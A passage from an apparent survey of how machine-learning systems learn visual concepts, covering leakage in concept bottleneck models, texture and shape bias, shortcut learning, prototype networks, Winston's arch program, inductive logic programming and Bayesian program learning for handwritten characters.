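When the list is complete, a template can make a task far easier to learn by splitting it into known conditions. A filled-in Sudoku is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, which makes 27 conditions. Skirzyński and colleagues tested models on checking pictures of handwritten boards. The models had to be right 99% of the time when they answered, and passed the remaining boards to a person. The standard bottleneck model could answer for about 80% of the boards, and an ordinary network for about 3%. Lower resolution reduced the bottleneck model's share to 59%, since small errors add up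 over 27 conditions.

### Leakage

On PartImageNet, true labels support an accuracy of about 12%, but some of the bottleneck models that Alshami and colleagues tested reached 71% to 75%. They could do this because their scores are "soft", which means they are numbers such as 0.93 instead of a plain yes or no. The decimals can carry information about the category that doesn't belong to the named concept, which is called leakage.

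Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $f$ scores "black wings" at 0.98 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. Both birds have black wings, but $g$ can separate them with a cutoff at 0.95. The explanation would name wing colour, although the difference between the scores might come from the beak. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example with two scores. A network could tell cats from dogs, which both have fur and a tail, by rating "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs.

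In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage by reducing the X-ray model to a single concept. Predictions from the true value of the tenth concept alone had a typical error of 0.80. A jointly trained model that predicted from a single score labelled with that concept had an error of 0.44, so the score contained information beyond the concept itself. Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to 0.80, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that only independent training might work as intended.

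Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then showed that sequential training also leaks. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. The correct answer to both was always no, so the concepts could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two scores told odd from even with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A soft score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no, and this distance varies between digits.

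Giving the model a spare, unnamed score for whatever the list had missed did not help either. In a test with three independent concepts, one of them missing from the list, the spare score did not reliably capture the missing concept, and the named scores still carried information about each other. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

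A score can also rely on the wrong part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that influenced each score, and found that the "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird and the "leg colour" score didn't depend especially on the leg. Every bird of a species has the same attribute labels in this dataset, so the network can predict leg colour from anything that identifies the species, and training doesn't favour using the leg.

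Heat maps are an uncertain tool, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledged. In 2026 tests, Alshami and colleagues measured how much of a score's evidence fell on the right part of the bird. The share was 26% to 40% by one method and 53% to 68% by another. On Pascal-Part, where the parts are smaller, it stayed below 10% by all three methods they tried.

#### Measuring it

Alshami and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a score $\hat{c}_j$ with the true concept $c_j$:

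$$\text{leakage}_j = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_j;y) - I(c_j;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the category $y$ before the score is known, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty the score or the concept removes. In the digit experiment, the concept "is a 4" is always false and removes no uncertainty, so everything its score reveals about whether the digit is odd or even is leakage. The formula takes one score at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when $g$ compares two scores, as it might with those for fur and tail.

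Other tests look at the whole model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so that they carry no information about the category, and retrains the model. If it still does better than chance, it must be using something else. The model proposed in that paper showed no sign of leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, turning 0.93 into 1, for example. With concepts that software had chosen or labelled, accuracy generally fell about as much as it did with true labels. No answer had changed, so the models had been relying on the exact scores.

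#### How far the cures work

The obvious fix is to pass on only a yes or no for each attribute, which makes a "hard" model. Havasi and colleagues tried this on the birds in 2022. They also tried a version that predicts the attributes one after another, using the earlier answers, so it can learn, for instance, that an animal with scales has no fur.

| Model | All 112 attributes right | Species right |
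|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training with small λ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, attributes in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The last model identified species nearly as well as the soft one, and correcting its attributes helped, as it should. Training it took about five times as long. But the attribute labels are the same for every bird of a species, so getting all 112 right is almost the same task as identifying the species. A model could identify the species first and then infer the leg colour from it. It would pass a test for leakage even though its prediction of leg colour didn't come from looking at the legs.

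Hard models also have no way round a short list. In the 2026 comparison they showed almost no leakage, but on PartImageNet they identified only 9% to 10% of the objects. Havasi and colleagues have a remedy for this, a side channel of additional yes-or-no features that the model learns without names. It restored the lost accuracy in their tests, and it makes it possible to estimate how complete the list is:

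$$C = \frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,\mathbf{x})}$$

This is the information that the concepts $c$ provide about the category, divided by the information that the concepts and the image provide together. A value of 1 means that the image adds no information about the category beyond the concepts. A lower value means that the explanation is incomplete, but the reader at least knows that it is.

Other fixes keep the soft scores. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues obtain them by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and report that the resulting scores contain no leaked information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that training a score to predict a concept does nothing to keep other information out, and proposes a "minimal" model that limits each score to its concept. In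 the tests by Alshami and colleagues, this model had the highest accuracy on bird species, 74%, but got only 72% of the attributes right, while the others got 95% or 96%.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) rejects the view that leakage is always undesirable. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts extra information about the category when the concept list is incomplete and the model keeps that information under control, but it never accepts a score that carries information about a different concept. Allowing some leakage is reasonable if accuracy is the aim. For someone who wants an explanation, a side channel seems clearly better, because it doesn't present the unexplained part of a decision as a concept such as wing colour.

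### Concepts that people cannot define

All these methods assume that somebody can say what to look for, and experts often can't. Professionals who sort day-old chicks by sex, for example, do it at a glance, and trainees traditionally learned by long practice beside them. It took outside research to find a feature that could be put into words. In 1987, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar worked with a veteran sorter, identified a simple difference in shape that distinguishes the sexes in most of the hard cases, and described it on a single page. Novices who read the page did about as well as professionals on a set of photographs.

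Some categories may have no definition. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Many have winners and need skill, but a child throwing a ball at a wall can't win, and some games depend on luck alone. He concluded that games are like members of a family, some of whom share a build and others a nose, with no one feature common to all. He called this family resemblance.

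In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found a similar pattern in everyday categories such as furniture and fruit. People agree that some members are better examples than others (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin), and they are quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs. She and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the attributes of many items. The most typical members of a category shared many attributes with the others, and the least typical shared few.

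A template that adds up evidence can describe such a category, but a list of conditions that must all hold can't. Suppose there are four features and four games, and each game lacks a different feature. No feature is common to all four games, but the rule "has at least three of the four features" covers them all. The weighted sums in a concept bottleneck model can express this rule, and so can the total cost of a pictorial structure. They can also give a robin a better score than a penguin.

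A person still has to think of the four features, and a new game may need a fifth. Most people would find it much easier to point to twenty games than to write that list.

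## Learning from examples without a stated definition

Most image classifiers learn from labelled examples, much as a child learns what a game is from seeing games. Some fit a network to the pictures, and others store the pictures and compare new ones with them. Neither approach needs a list of features or produces a definition.

### What a trained network stores

A trained network stores its weights, not the pictures it learned from. In a convolutional network, the standard kind for images in the 2010s, many of the weights form small grids that slide across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it and adds up the results. For example, a 3 × 3 grid might have −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. On an evenly lit wall the sum is 0, because the outer columns cancel. Where the picture changes from black (0)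 on the left to bright (9) on the right, the sum is 3 × 9 = 27, so this grid detects vertical edges. The next layer slides its own grids over these sums and can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners or stripes.

Training can produce any detector that reduces the loss, so nobody has to specify an edge detector. ResNet-50, a widely studied network from 2015, has 25.6 million weights, none of which people set by hand.

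The usual account was that a network's successive layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and those parts into objects such as cars. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this against the rival idea that networks recognise objects mostly by texture, for example an elephant by its skin rather than its outline.

### Texture or shape

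They took 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories and 48 photographs of textures. A program that repaints one picture in the style of another combined them into 1,280 new pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, classified the same pictures. The result is the shape bias,

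$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that match the outline ("cat") and $n_{\text{texture}}$ those that match the surface ("elephant"). Any other answer is left out.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

A network can classify many ImageNet photographs without learning outlines. A version of ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels ranked the correct category in its top five, out of 1,000, for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so texture no longer predicted the category. The restricted network's top-five accuracy on these pictures was only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so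 the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures rather than the network's design.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found problems with the test. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the picture than the shape does. The buttons that people clicked also showed silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each viewer kept. They smoothed the picture to remove texture, or cut it into squares and shuffled them to disrupt shape. Shuffling nine large squares destroys the overall outline, and shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up the parts.

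| Accuracy kept after | Smoothing | Shuffling 9 squares | Shuffling 36 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance fell far more when parts were broken up than when texture was removed, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between the squares, which may account for some of the drop. The results of CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, were very close to people's.

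Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the original pictures are hard to recognise. For instance, a bear with the texture of clocks no longer looks like a bear. When ImageNet networks could give any answer, their answers matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. With clearer pictures and a different measure, ResNet-50's texture bias fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which amounts to no bias.

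"Texture bias" therefore seems too strong a name, but older networks did rely on small details much more than people do. This matters for a concept like the arch, which depends on how its parts are arranged.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, directly tested whether models use the arrangement of an image's parts to recognize objects. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly, so guessing among the nine categories succeeds about once in 81 tries. A network trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%. SigLIP, a network of the same type and size that learned from captions, scored 78%, although the two are almost equally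 accurate on ImageNet (76% and 75%).

Training on repainted pictures, which had greatly raised the shape bias, made little or no difference to this score. Evidently, a network can stop relying on texture without starting to use the arrangement of parts. The score of another high-scoring network, DINOv2, fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues restricted its middle layers so that each small image patch could exchange information only with its close neighbours.

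### Current models

Newer models do better on the original pictures. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported shape biases of 92% to 99% for three image generators used as classifiers. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that vision-language models had shape biases of about 53% to 74% when they chose from a list.

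Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested recent open models and people on seven feature conflicts other than shape versus texture. In one test, the name of a different object was written across the picture. People named the pictured object 67.5% of the time, Gemma-4-12B 93.4% and InternVL3.5-8B 56.7%. Across sizes of Qwen3.5, the figure ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. Another test combined the coarse, blurred form of one object with the fine detail of another. People identified the picture by the coarse form 79.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 44.1%.

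When told to use written words as the cue, models almost always did, but telling Gemma to use the coarse form raised its use of that cue only to 56.5%. Giving the models five worked examples almost never helped. It is therefore hard to predict from a model's family or size which features it uses, and telling it to use a particular feature does not guarantee that it will.

### Shortcuts

A model can use the background as a shortcut, such as the water behind a water bird, which isn't part of the animal the way an elephant's skin is. Large vision-language models still rely on backgrounds. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), they may report an object that isn't in the picture because the picture shows its usual background.

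Unlike backgrounds, some shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. Photographers tend to use longer lenses for football than for plots of land, for example, so traces of the lens help predict the subject.

To test whether networks use links between compression traces and image categories, researchers assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet category and varied how many photographs followed this scheme. When the link was strong, a ResNet-50 became worse at recognising ordinary photographs and better at recognising those compressed by the same scheme. Its features also became more informative about the make of the camera, even though the scheme was unrelated to it. Randomly blurring the training pictures, changing their colours and turning some of them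 grey made the network much less sensitive to such traces.

### Classification by comparison

The nearest-neighbour method is the simplest way to classify by comparison. It stores the labelled pictures, finds the *k* most similar to a new one and assigns the most common label among them. It needs no training, but someone has to decide what counts as similar.

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly. Suppose a row of five pixels shows a thin, bright vertical line as 0, 0, 9, 0, 0. If the line moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, and the Euclidean distance between the two rows is √(9² + 9²) ≈ 12.7. The distance from the original row to an empty row is only 9, so by this measure the original row is more similar to an empty row than to one with the same line moved by a pixel.

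Comparing the features a trained network computes works much better, but similarity then depends on those features, including any shortcuts. Stojnić and colleagues measured part of the effect of compression by comparing features. They compressed the stored pictures of either the right category or the wrong categories in the same way as the test picture, which changed how often the nearest neighbours gave the right label.

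#### Prototype networks

Nearest-neighbour methods compare whole pictures, so they don't show which part of a bird made it similar to another. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts. Its explanations take the form "this is a clay-colored sparrow because its head looks like that sparrow's head and its wing bars look like those wing bars".

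A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each species, which are lists of numbers of the same length. For each prototype $\mathbf{p}_j$, it finds the patch that matches best and computes the similarity

$$s_j = \max_{\mathbf{z}}\ \log\frac{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\|^2+1}{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\|^2+\varepsilon}$$

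where $\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}_j\|^2$ is the squared distance between the two lists and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the score finite when they are identical. The score for species $k$ is the weighted sum

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$$

Here is a small case with invented distances, two prototypes per species and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$:

| Prototype | Squared distance to best patch | Similarity |
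|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored sparrow, head | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Clay-colored sparrow, wing | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 1 | 0.7 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the clay-colored sparrow scores 7.0 and Brewer's sparrow 3.1. The usual conversion of scores to probabilities gives the clay-colored sparrow a probability of $e^{7.0}/(e^{7.0}+e^{3.1})$, or about 98%.

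Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that every photograph has a patch close to some prototype of its own species and no patches close to prototypes of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species, so that every prototype can be shown as a picture. The third adjusts the weights that connect prototypes to species, pushing the weights between a prototype and other species towards zero. People supply the species labels and the number of prototypes, but they don't have to define what a head or a wing is.

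ProtoPNet was tested on cropped bird photographs with six different networks. It was more accurate than the same network without prototypes in two cases, and at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate in the others. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8% accuracy.

### When similar patches do not look similar

The explanation makes sense to a person only if the patches the network scores as similar are also the ones that look similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a network can score patches as similar when they look different, and as dissimilar when they look alike.

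In the first experiment, the researchers took a correctly classified photograph of a bird and a prototype that matched a sensible part of it, such as the head. They then changed the brightness of some pixels by at most 8 levels out of 255, too little for people to notice, so that the prototype matched the bird's stomach better than the original part. The network still named the right species. They tried this with the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 photographs. At least one attempt succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93% with another. Somebody has to compute such changes on purpose, so the experiment shows that matches can go wrong but not how often they do in ordinary use.

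The second experiment is more worrying because it needs no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed all the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if they came from a different source. The networks correctly classified 80% to 82% of test photographs when the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. Although compression clearly had a large effect, the explanations still showed one bird's head beside another. The similarity scores dropped sharply without compression, even though a person can hardly tell the two versions of a photograph apart.

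Both problems have partial remedies. Including deliberately altered pictures in training reduced the first attack's success rate to 34% and 27% on the two networks, but it also cut their accuracy from 76% to 56% and from 80% to 59%. Randomly compressing half of the training pictures brought accuracy to between 75% and 78% on both kinds of test photograph and made the similarity scores much steadier. This takes little effort, but someone must first suspect that compression is the problem. Stojnić and colleagues found, however, that training against one invisible trace also made networks less sensitive to others.

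### Which property counted?

Even when two patches look alike, the explanation doesn't show which similarity mattered. Suppose a classifier's explanation for the label "arch" is a stored picture of a red wedge on two uprights. The picture shows the colour, the wedge and the gap between the uprights, any of which might have made the difference.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a description to each prototype. The method changes one property of a picture at a time, such as its hue, contrast, texture or shape, and measures how far the similarity score falls. If removing the colour barely affects the score but distorting the outline halves it, the description lists shape as important. This answers the objection only for the listed properties. People wrote that list, and it includes neither compression nor "the uprights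 do not touch". It is also hard to change one property without affecting others, as the arguments over texture show.

Other work changes the prototypes themselves. *OPAL* (2026) replaces ProtoPNet's multi-stage training with a single stage, and also describes several earlier alternatives. PIP-Net is designed to learn prototypes that correspond to recognisable parts, and it adds up only a few scores. EPIC produces prototype explanations for an existing network without changing its predictions. MCPNet finds prototypes at several levels of detail, but this makes it harder to tell which image region each one refers to.

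These changes can make prototypes easier to recognise, but a person still has to work out what each one means. The survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) distinguishes between using prototypes to make a decision and giving them a meaning that people can read. Many networks do only the first, so their explanations show similarities to prototypes without naming a concept.

ProtoPNet also does not directly account for relations between parts. It finds the best match for each prototype anywhere in the image, then adds the match scores without considering where the matches lie relative to each other. If the prototypes for an arch were an upright and a long block, a picture with the long block underneath could score as well as an arch. The network's features may capture some of the arrangement, because each patch also carries information from its surroundings. A later version, Deformable ProtoPNet,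 brings position into the calculation by letting the relative positions of the parts adapt to the image. But it still shows the reader only matching patches, without stating that one block rests on another.

A prototype network provides precedents that people can inspect. Each prototype comes from a particular training photograph, and the network uses its similarity score to classify new images. A person can look up the photograph and check whether it has the right label, or whether the matching patch shows a bird or the branch it sits on. Chen and colleagues found that when the patches nearest to a prototype came from several species, the prototype usually showed background, and they could remove such prototypes automatically.

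A birdwatcher comparing two similar birds' heads can often tell what they have in common, but a doctor comparing two scans may not be able to do so when the pattern is unfamiliar. To learn from a set of arches that the uprights do not touch, someone still has to compare the examples, find the relation they share and check that the counterexamples lack it.

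## Learning the rule when the features are given

Patrick Winston's arch program makes this comparison automatically. It comes from his 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, which he published as a book chapter in 1975. The program keeps one description of an arch and revises it whenever a teacher shows it another structure and says whether that is an arch.

The description is a network, with a point for each block and labelled links for the relations between blocks. For the first arch, it records that block A is a brick, that B and C are upright bricks, and that B and C each support A. It doesn't yet record which of these facts matter. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, go through three more scenes that settle this:

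| Scene | Teacher's verdict | Main difference from the description | What the program changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brick on two uprights | arch | – | stores the description |
| 2. The uprights touch | not an arch | a new "touches" link | the uprights must not touch |
| 3. The uprights don't support the top block | not an arch | no "supports" links | the uprights must support the top block |
| 4. Wedge on two uprights | arch | shape of the top block | the top block can be any prism |

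Scenes 2 and 3 are near misses, Winston's term for structures that fail to be arches because of one important difference. The program at first classifies scene 2 as an arch, because that is the closest match in its memory, which also holds tables and towers. When the teacher says this is wrong, the program compares the two networks, finds the "touches" link and marks it as forbidden. A random heap of blocks would be much less useful, because it would differ from the arch in so many ways that the program couldn't identify which one disqualified it.

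For scene 4, the program looks for the smallest class in its memory that includes both bricks and wedges, and finds "prism". If the teacher then showed it an arch with a pyramid on top, it would have to move up to "object", which includes every block. After the four scenes, it defines an arch as a prism supported by two upright blocks that don't touch. It can then use "arch" as a term in later descriptions, such as describing a structure of nine blocks as a few arches instead of many links between individual blocks.

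People had given the program a lot of help. Adolfo Guzman's SEE, another hand-written program, divided the line drawings into blocks. Winston supplied spatial relations such as "supports" and "touches", and classes such as "prism". Without "prism", the program would have generalized straight to "object" after scene 4. The teacher also helped, because showing the program a structure that differs from an arch only in that its uprights touch is close to telling it that touching matters.

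Which examples the learner sees may matter more than their order. *Concept Learning*, a short paper from the universities of Edinburgh and Bonn, argues that Winston's program was an attempt at a "focussing" strategy, which gradually narrows the range of definitions that fit. The final result of focussing doesn't depend on the order of the examples, and if all the arches come before all the counterexamples, the learner never has to take back a conclusion.

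*Hybrid primal sketch* (Forbus, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern system similar to Winston's program. Neural networks outline and label the objects in a picture, and CogSketch computes relations such as "inside" and "above". The system then lines up each new example with earlier ones and keeps track of how often each statement holds. After ten arches, for instance, "B supports A" might hold in all of them and "A is red" in three, so colour gradually drops out of the description. The system learns without near misses, but people still chose the relations, and the experimenters set up the processing steps separately for each experiment.

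### Searching for a rule

Inductive logic programming, which Stephen Muggleton founded as a field in 1991, treats learning as a search through possible rules. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, describe its three inputs: background facts $B$, positive examples $E^+$ and negative examples $E^-$. The system looks for a set of rules $H$ such that

$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-$$

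where $\models$ means "logically implies". For the arch, the background facts say which blocks are upright, which support others and which touch, and the examples say which structures are arches.

These systems usually treat any fact missing from the list as false. If someone describing a near miss forgets to record that the two uprights touch, the system treats them as separate, and the example then has the same description as an arch but the label "not an arch".

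Some systems start from the examples and generalise. Cropper and Dumančić show how this works with a tiny Bongard problem, in which the task is to find what two images have in common. One image contains a triangle pointing down and a circle, and the other contains only a triangle pointing down. The system pairs each of the five facts about the first image with each of the three facts about the second, which gives 15 pairs. It discards those that combine different predicates, such as "circle" and "triangle", and is left with four. Wherever the two facts in a pair name different objects, it replaces the names with a letter, so "o1 is a triangle" and "o3 is a triangle" become "Y is a triangle". One of the four results is redundant, and the others form the rule

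$$\text{bongard}(X) \leftarrow \text{contains}(X,Y),\ \text{triangle}(Y),\ \text{points}(Y,\text{down})$$

This rule lists everything the images share according to the given facts. If both triangles happen to point down, the rule includes that condition until the system is given an example whose triangle points in another direction.

Other systems start with a very general rule and add conditions. The number of possible rules grows quickly. Suppose the vocabulary has four features (upright, wedge, red and large), two relations that depend on the order of the blocks (supports and left of), and one that doesn't (touches). For three blocks, the features give 4 × 3 = 12 yes-or-no facts. There are six ordered pairs of blocks, so the two ordered relations give another 12, and "touches" gives 3, for a total of 27. A rule can affirm or deny each fact, which makes 54 possible conditions. The arch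 rule has five conditions, and the number of ways to choose five is

$$\binom{54}{5} = 3{,}162{,}510$$

This number falls to 2,583,360 if we leave out sets that contain both a fact and its negation. A computer can check that many rules quickly. But if the vocabulary doubles to 54 facts, there are about 111 million sets of five conditions. With the original vocabulary and ten blocks instead of three, there are about 342 billion.

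A system can skip most of them. If a rule rejects a real arch, adding conditions will not make it accept that arch, so the system can ignore every longer version of the rule. If a rule accepts a counterexample, removing conditions will not make it reject that counterexample, so the system can ignore every shorter version. Progol, an influential system from 1995, narrows the search further by starting with one positive example and considering only conditions that are true of it. Each of the 27 facts is either true or false of a given arch, so one arch reduces the 54 conditions to 27 and the sets of five conditions to 80,730.

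This makes it possible to learn from very few examples, sometimes only one, but the user still has to choose the vocabulary well. Irrelevant relations slow down the search and make learning worse, so supplying every relation that might be needed doesn't solve the problem. Cropper and Dumančić acknowledge that the field is often criticized for relying on handmade background knowledge.

### Templates for rules

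Users often restrict the form of the rules as well, to keep the search manageable. One way to do this is with a metarule, a rule that has blanks where the relations should be. The "chain" metarule is

$$P(A,B) \leftarrow Q(A,C),\ R(C,B)$$

and the system has to find relations for $P$, $Q$ and $R$. If $Q$ and $R$ are both "supports", the result is a definition of indirect support, in which A supports a block that supports B. With three relations available, there are only nine ways to fill the two blanks on the right. A metarule is a partial template.

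The user must therefore already know roughly what the answer looks like. The chain metarule can't produce the arch rule, which has five conditions, one of them negative. Cropper and Dumančić call choosing metarules a major challenge, and *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) raises the same problem. Its system, Popper, requires the user to specify only which predicates may appear on each side of the arrow. It uses each failed rule to exclude others that would fail for the same reason.

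Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, use a looser template. Their "program template" sets how many helper relations the system may define, how many objects each one involves and how many steps of inference are allowed. For each rule, it also sets how many extra variables the rule may introduce and whether it may use the helpers. The system generates every rule that fits the template and assigns weights to these candidates. It then adjusts the weights by the same method used to train neural networks, until the rules' conclusions match the labels.

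In their system, every rule has exactly two conditions, no relation involves more than two objects, and there is no "not". To learn the arch, it would need "apart" as a ready-made relation, and it would have to break the rule into pieces such as these:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{pillar}(Y,X) &\leftarrow \text{upright}(Y),\ \text{supports}(Y,X)\\
\text{partner}(Y,X) &\leftarrow \text{apart}(Y,Z),\ \text{pillar}(Z,X)\\
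\text{arch}(X) &\leftarrow \text{pillar}(Y,X),\ \text{partner}(Y,X)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here X is the top block. The names "pillar" and "partner" are there to help the reader, since the system would only number its helpers. This solution requires a template that allows two helpers, each relating two objects, and three steps of inference. Someone who already knows the answer can easily work that out. Evans and Grefenstette also discuss having the computer try larger and larger templates, so that the user doesn't have to guess, but this makes the search longer.

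The weights make the system more tolerant of errors than ordinary logic. It performed reasonably well when up to 20% of the training labels were wrong, and it could learn from the uncertain output of a network recognizing handwritten digits. The main drawback is memory use, because the system stores a weight for every pair of candidate rules that could together define a relation. If each of the two rules has 1,000 candidates, one relation needs a million weights.

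*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) learns rules from predicates that people supply, without a template specifying the form of each rule. It learns which conditions to combine, using approximate versions of "and" and "or" that work on probabilities. "And" takes roughly the lowest value among its conditions, and "or" roughly the highest. For example, if a detector gives "upright" 0.9, "supports" 0.8 and "apart" 0.3, a rule that requires all three gets about 0.3. In tests, the system reliably recovered the correct rules from uncertain facts, and it still worked when a moderate number of labels were wrong.

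### Characters as drawing programs

In all these systems, the facts come from people or from separate detectors. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed in 2015 that a system can also find a concept's parts in an image if it has a good model of how people produce such images. Their method, Bayesian program learning, learns a new handwritten character from a single picture.

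The system represents each character as a program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the short pen movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke begins relative to earlier ones. A "T" and a "+", for instance, can consist of the same two strokes and differ only in where the strokes meet. According to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), learning a character here means being able to recognise and draw new examples of it.

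The designers decided that characters consist of strokes, pen movements and joins. The system learned which pen movements are common, and how they usually combine, from recordings of people drawing 964 characters from 30 alphabets. Its tests used only images of characters from other alphabets.

In the main test, the system sees a new character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, each drawn by someone else. For each of the 20, it searches for programs that could have produced the picture, and then estimates how likely they are to produce the new one:

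$$P(\text{new}\mid\text{old}) \approx \sum_k w_k\, P(\text{new}\mid\text{program}_k)$$

The weight $w_k$ is larger for programs that explain the old picture better. A program never draws a character exactly the same way twice, so the calculation allows for normal variation in handwriting. The system chooses the character with the highest probability.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed the first years of work on this test. They also reported results for a harder version, in which systems learn about handwriting from only five alphabets. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, later built a neural network that beat the original system when it had all 30. The error rates were:

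| | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Network trained on one-shot tasks | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin | 2.5% | 21% |
| Polis and Ilin, with rotated characters | 1.75% | 4.9% |

People might have done better with more time and an incentive to be accurate, since they answered quickly and had no such incentive. They also have a lifetime of experience with writing, so the number of alphabets in the table doesn't apply to them.

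Polis and Ilin's network divides both pictures into a 16 × 16 grid and learns which patches correspond. The patches it matches tend to belong to the same strokes, although it isn't given any information about strokes. It reached 100% accuracy with 30 alphabets when it could use the fact that the 20 new pictures in each round all showed different characters. This makes the task easier, because a confident match for one picture rules out that character for the others.

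Drawing programs are therefore no longer necessary for recognising a new character from one example, but they greatly reduce the background training needed. Cutting that training from 30 alphabets to five hardly affected Bayesian program learning, while the network's error rate rose from 2.5% to 21%. Polis and Ilin recovered most of this loss by rotating the training characters in quarter turns and treating each rotated version as a new character. This suits handwriting better than many other subjects. On photographs, the network relied more on similar textures than on corresponding parts.

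Drawing programs are useful for more than classification. They can draw new examples of a character, which a network that only scores how well two pictures match can't do. When judges tried to tell the system's examples from people's, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. As of 2019, no other system had attempted all five tasks that Lake and colleagues set, which included dividing a character into strokes and inventing new characters in the style of an alphabet.

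Lake and colleagues defend the built-in knowledge. They argue that people never learn characters from scratch either, and that a fair test should allow the assumptions people bring to the task. This is a good argument if the aim is to learn as people do. But because the knowledge is built in, we can learn little from the system's success about how a machine could come up with the concept of a stroke by itself.

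### Drawing programs for language models

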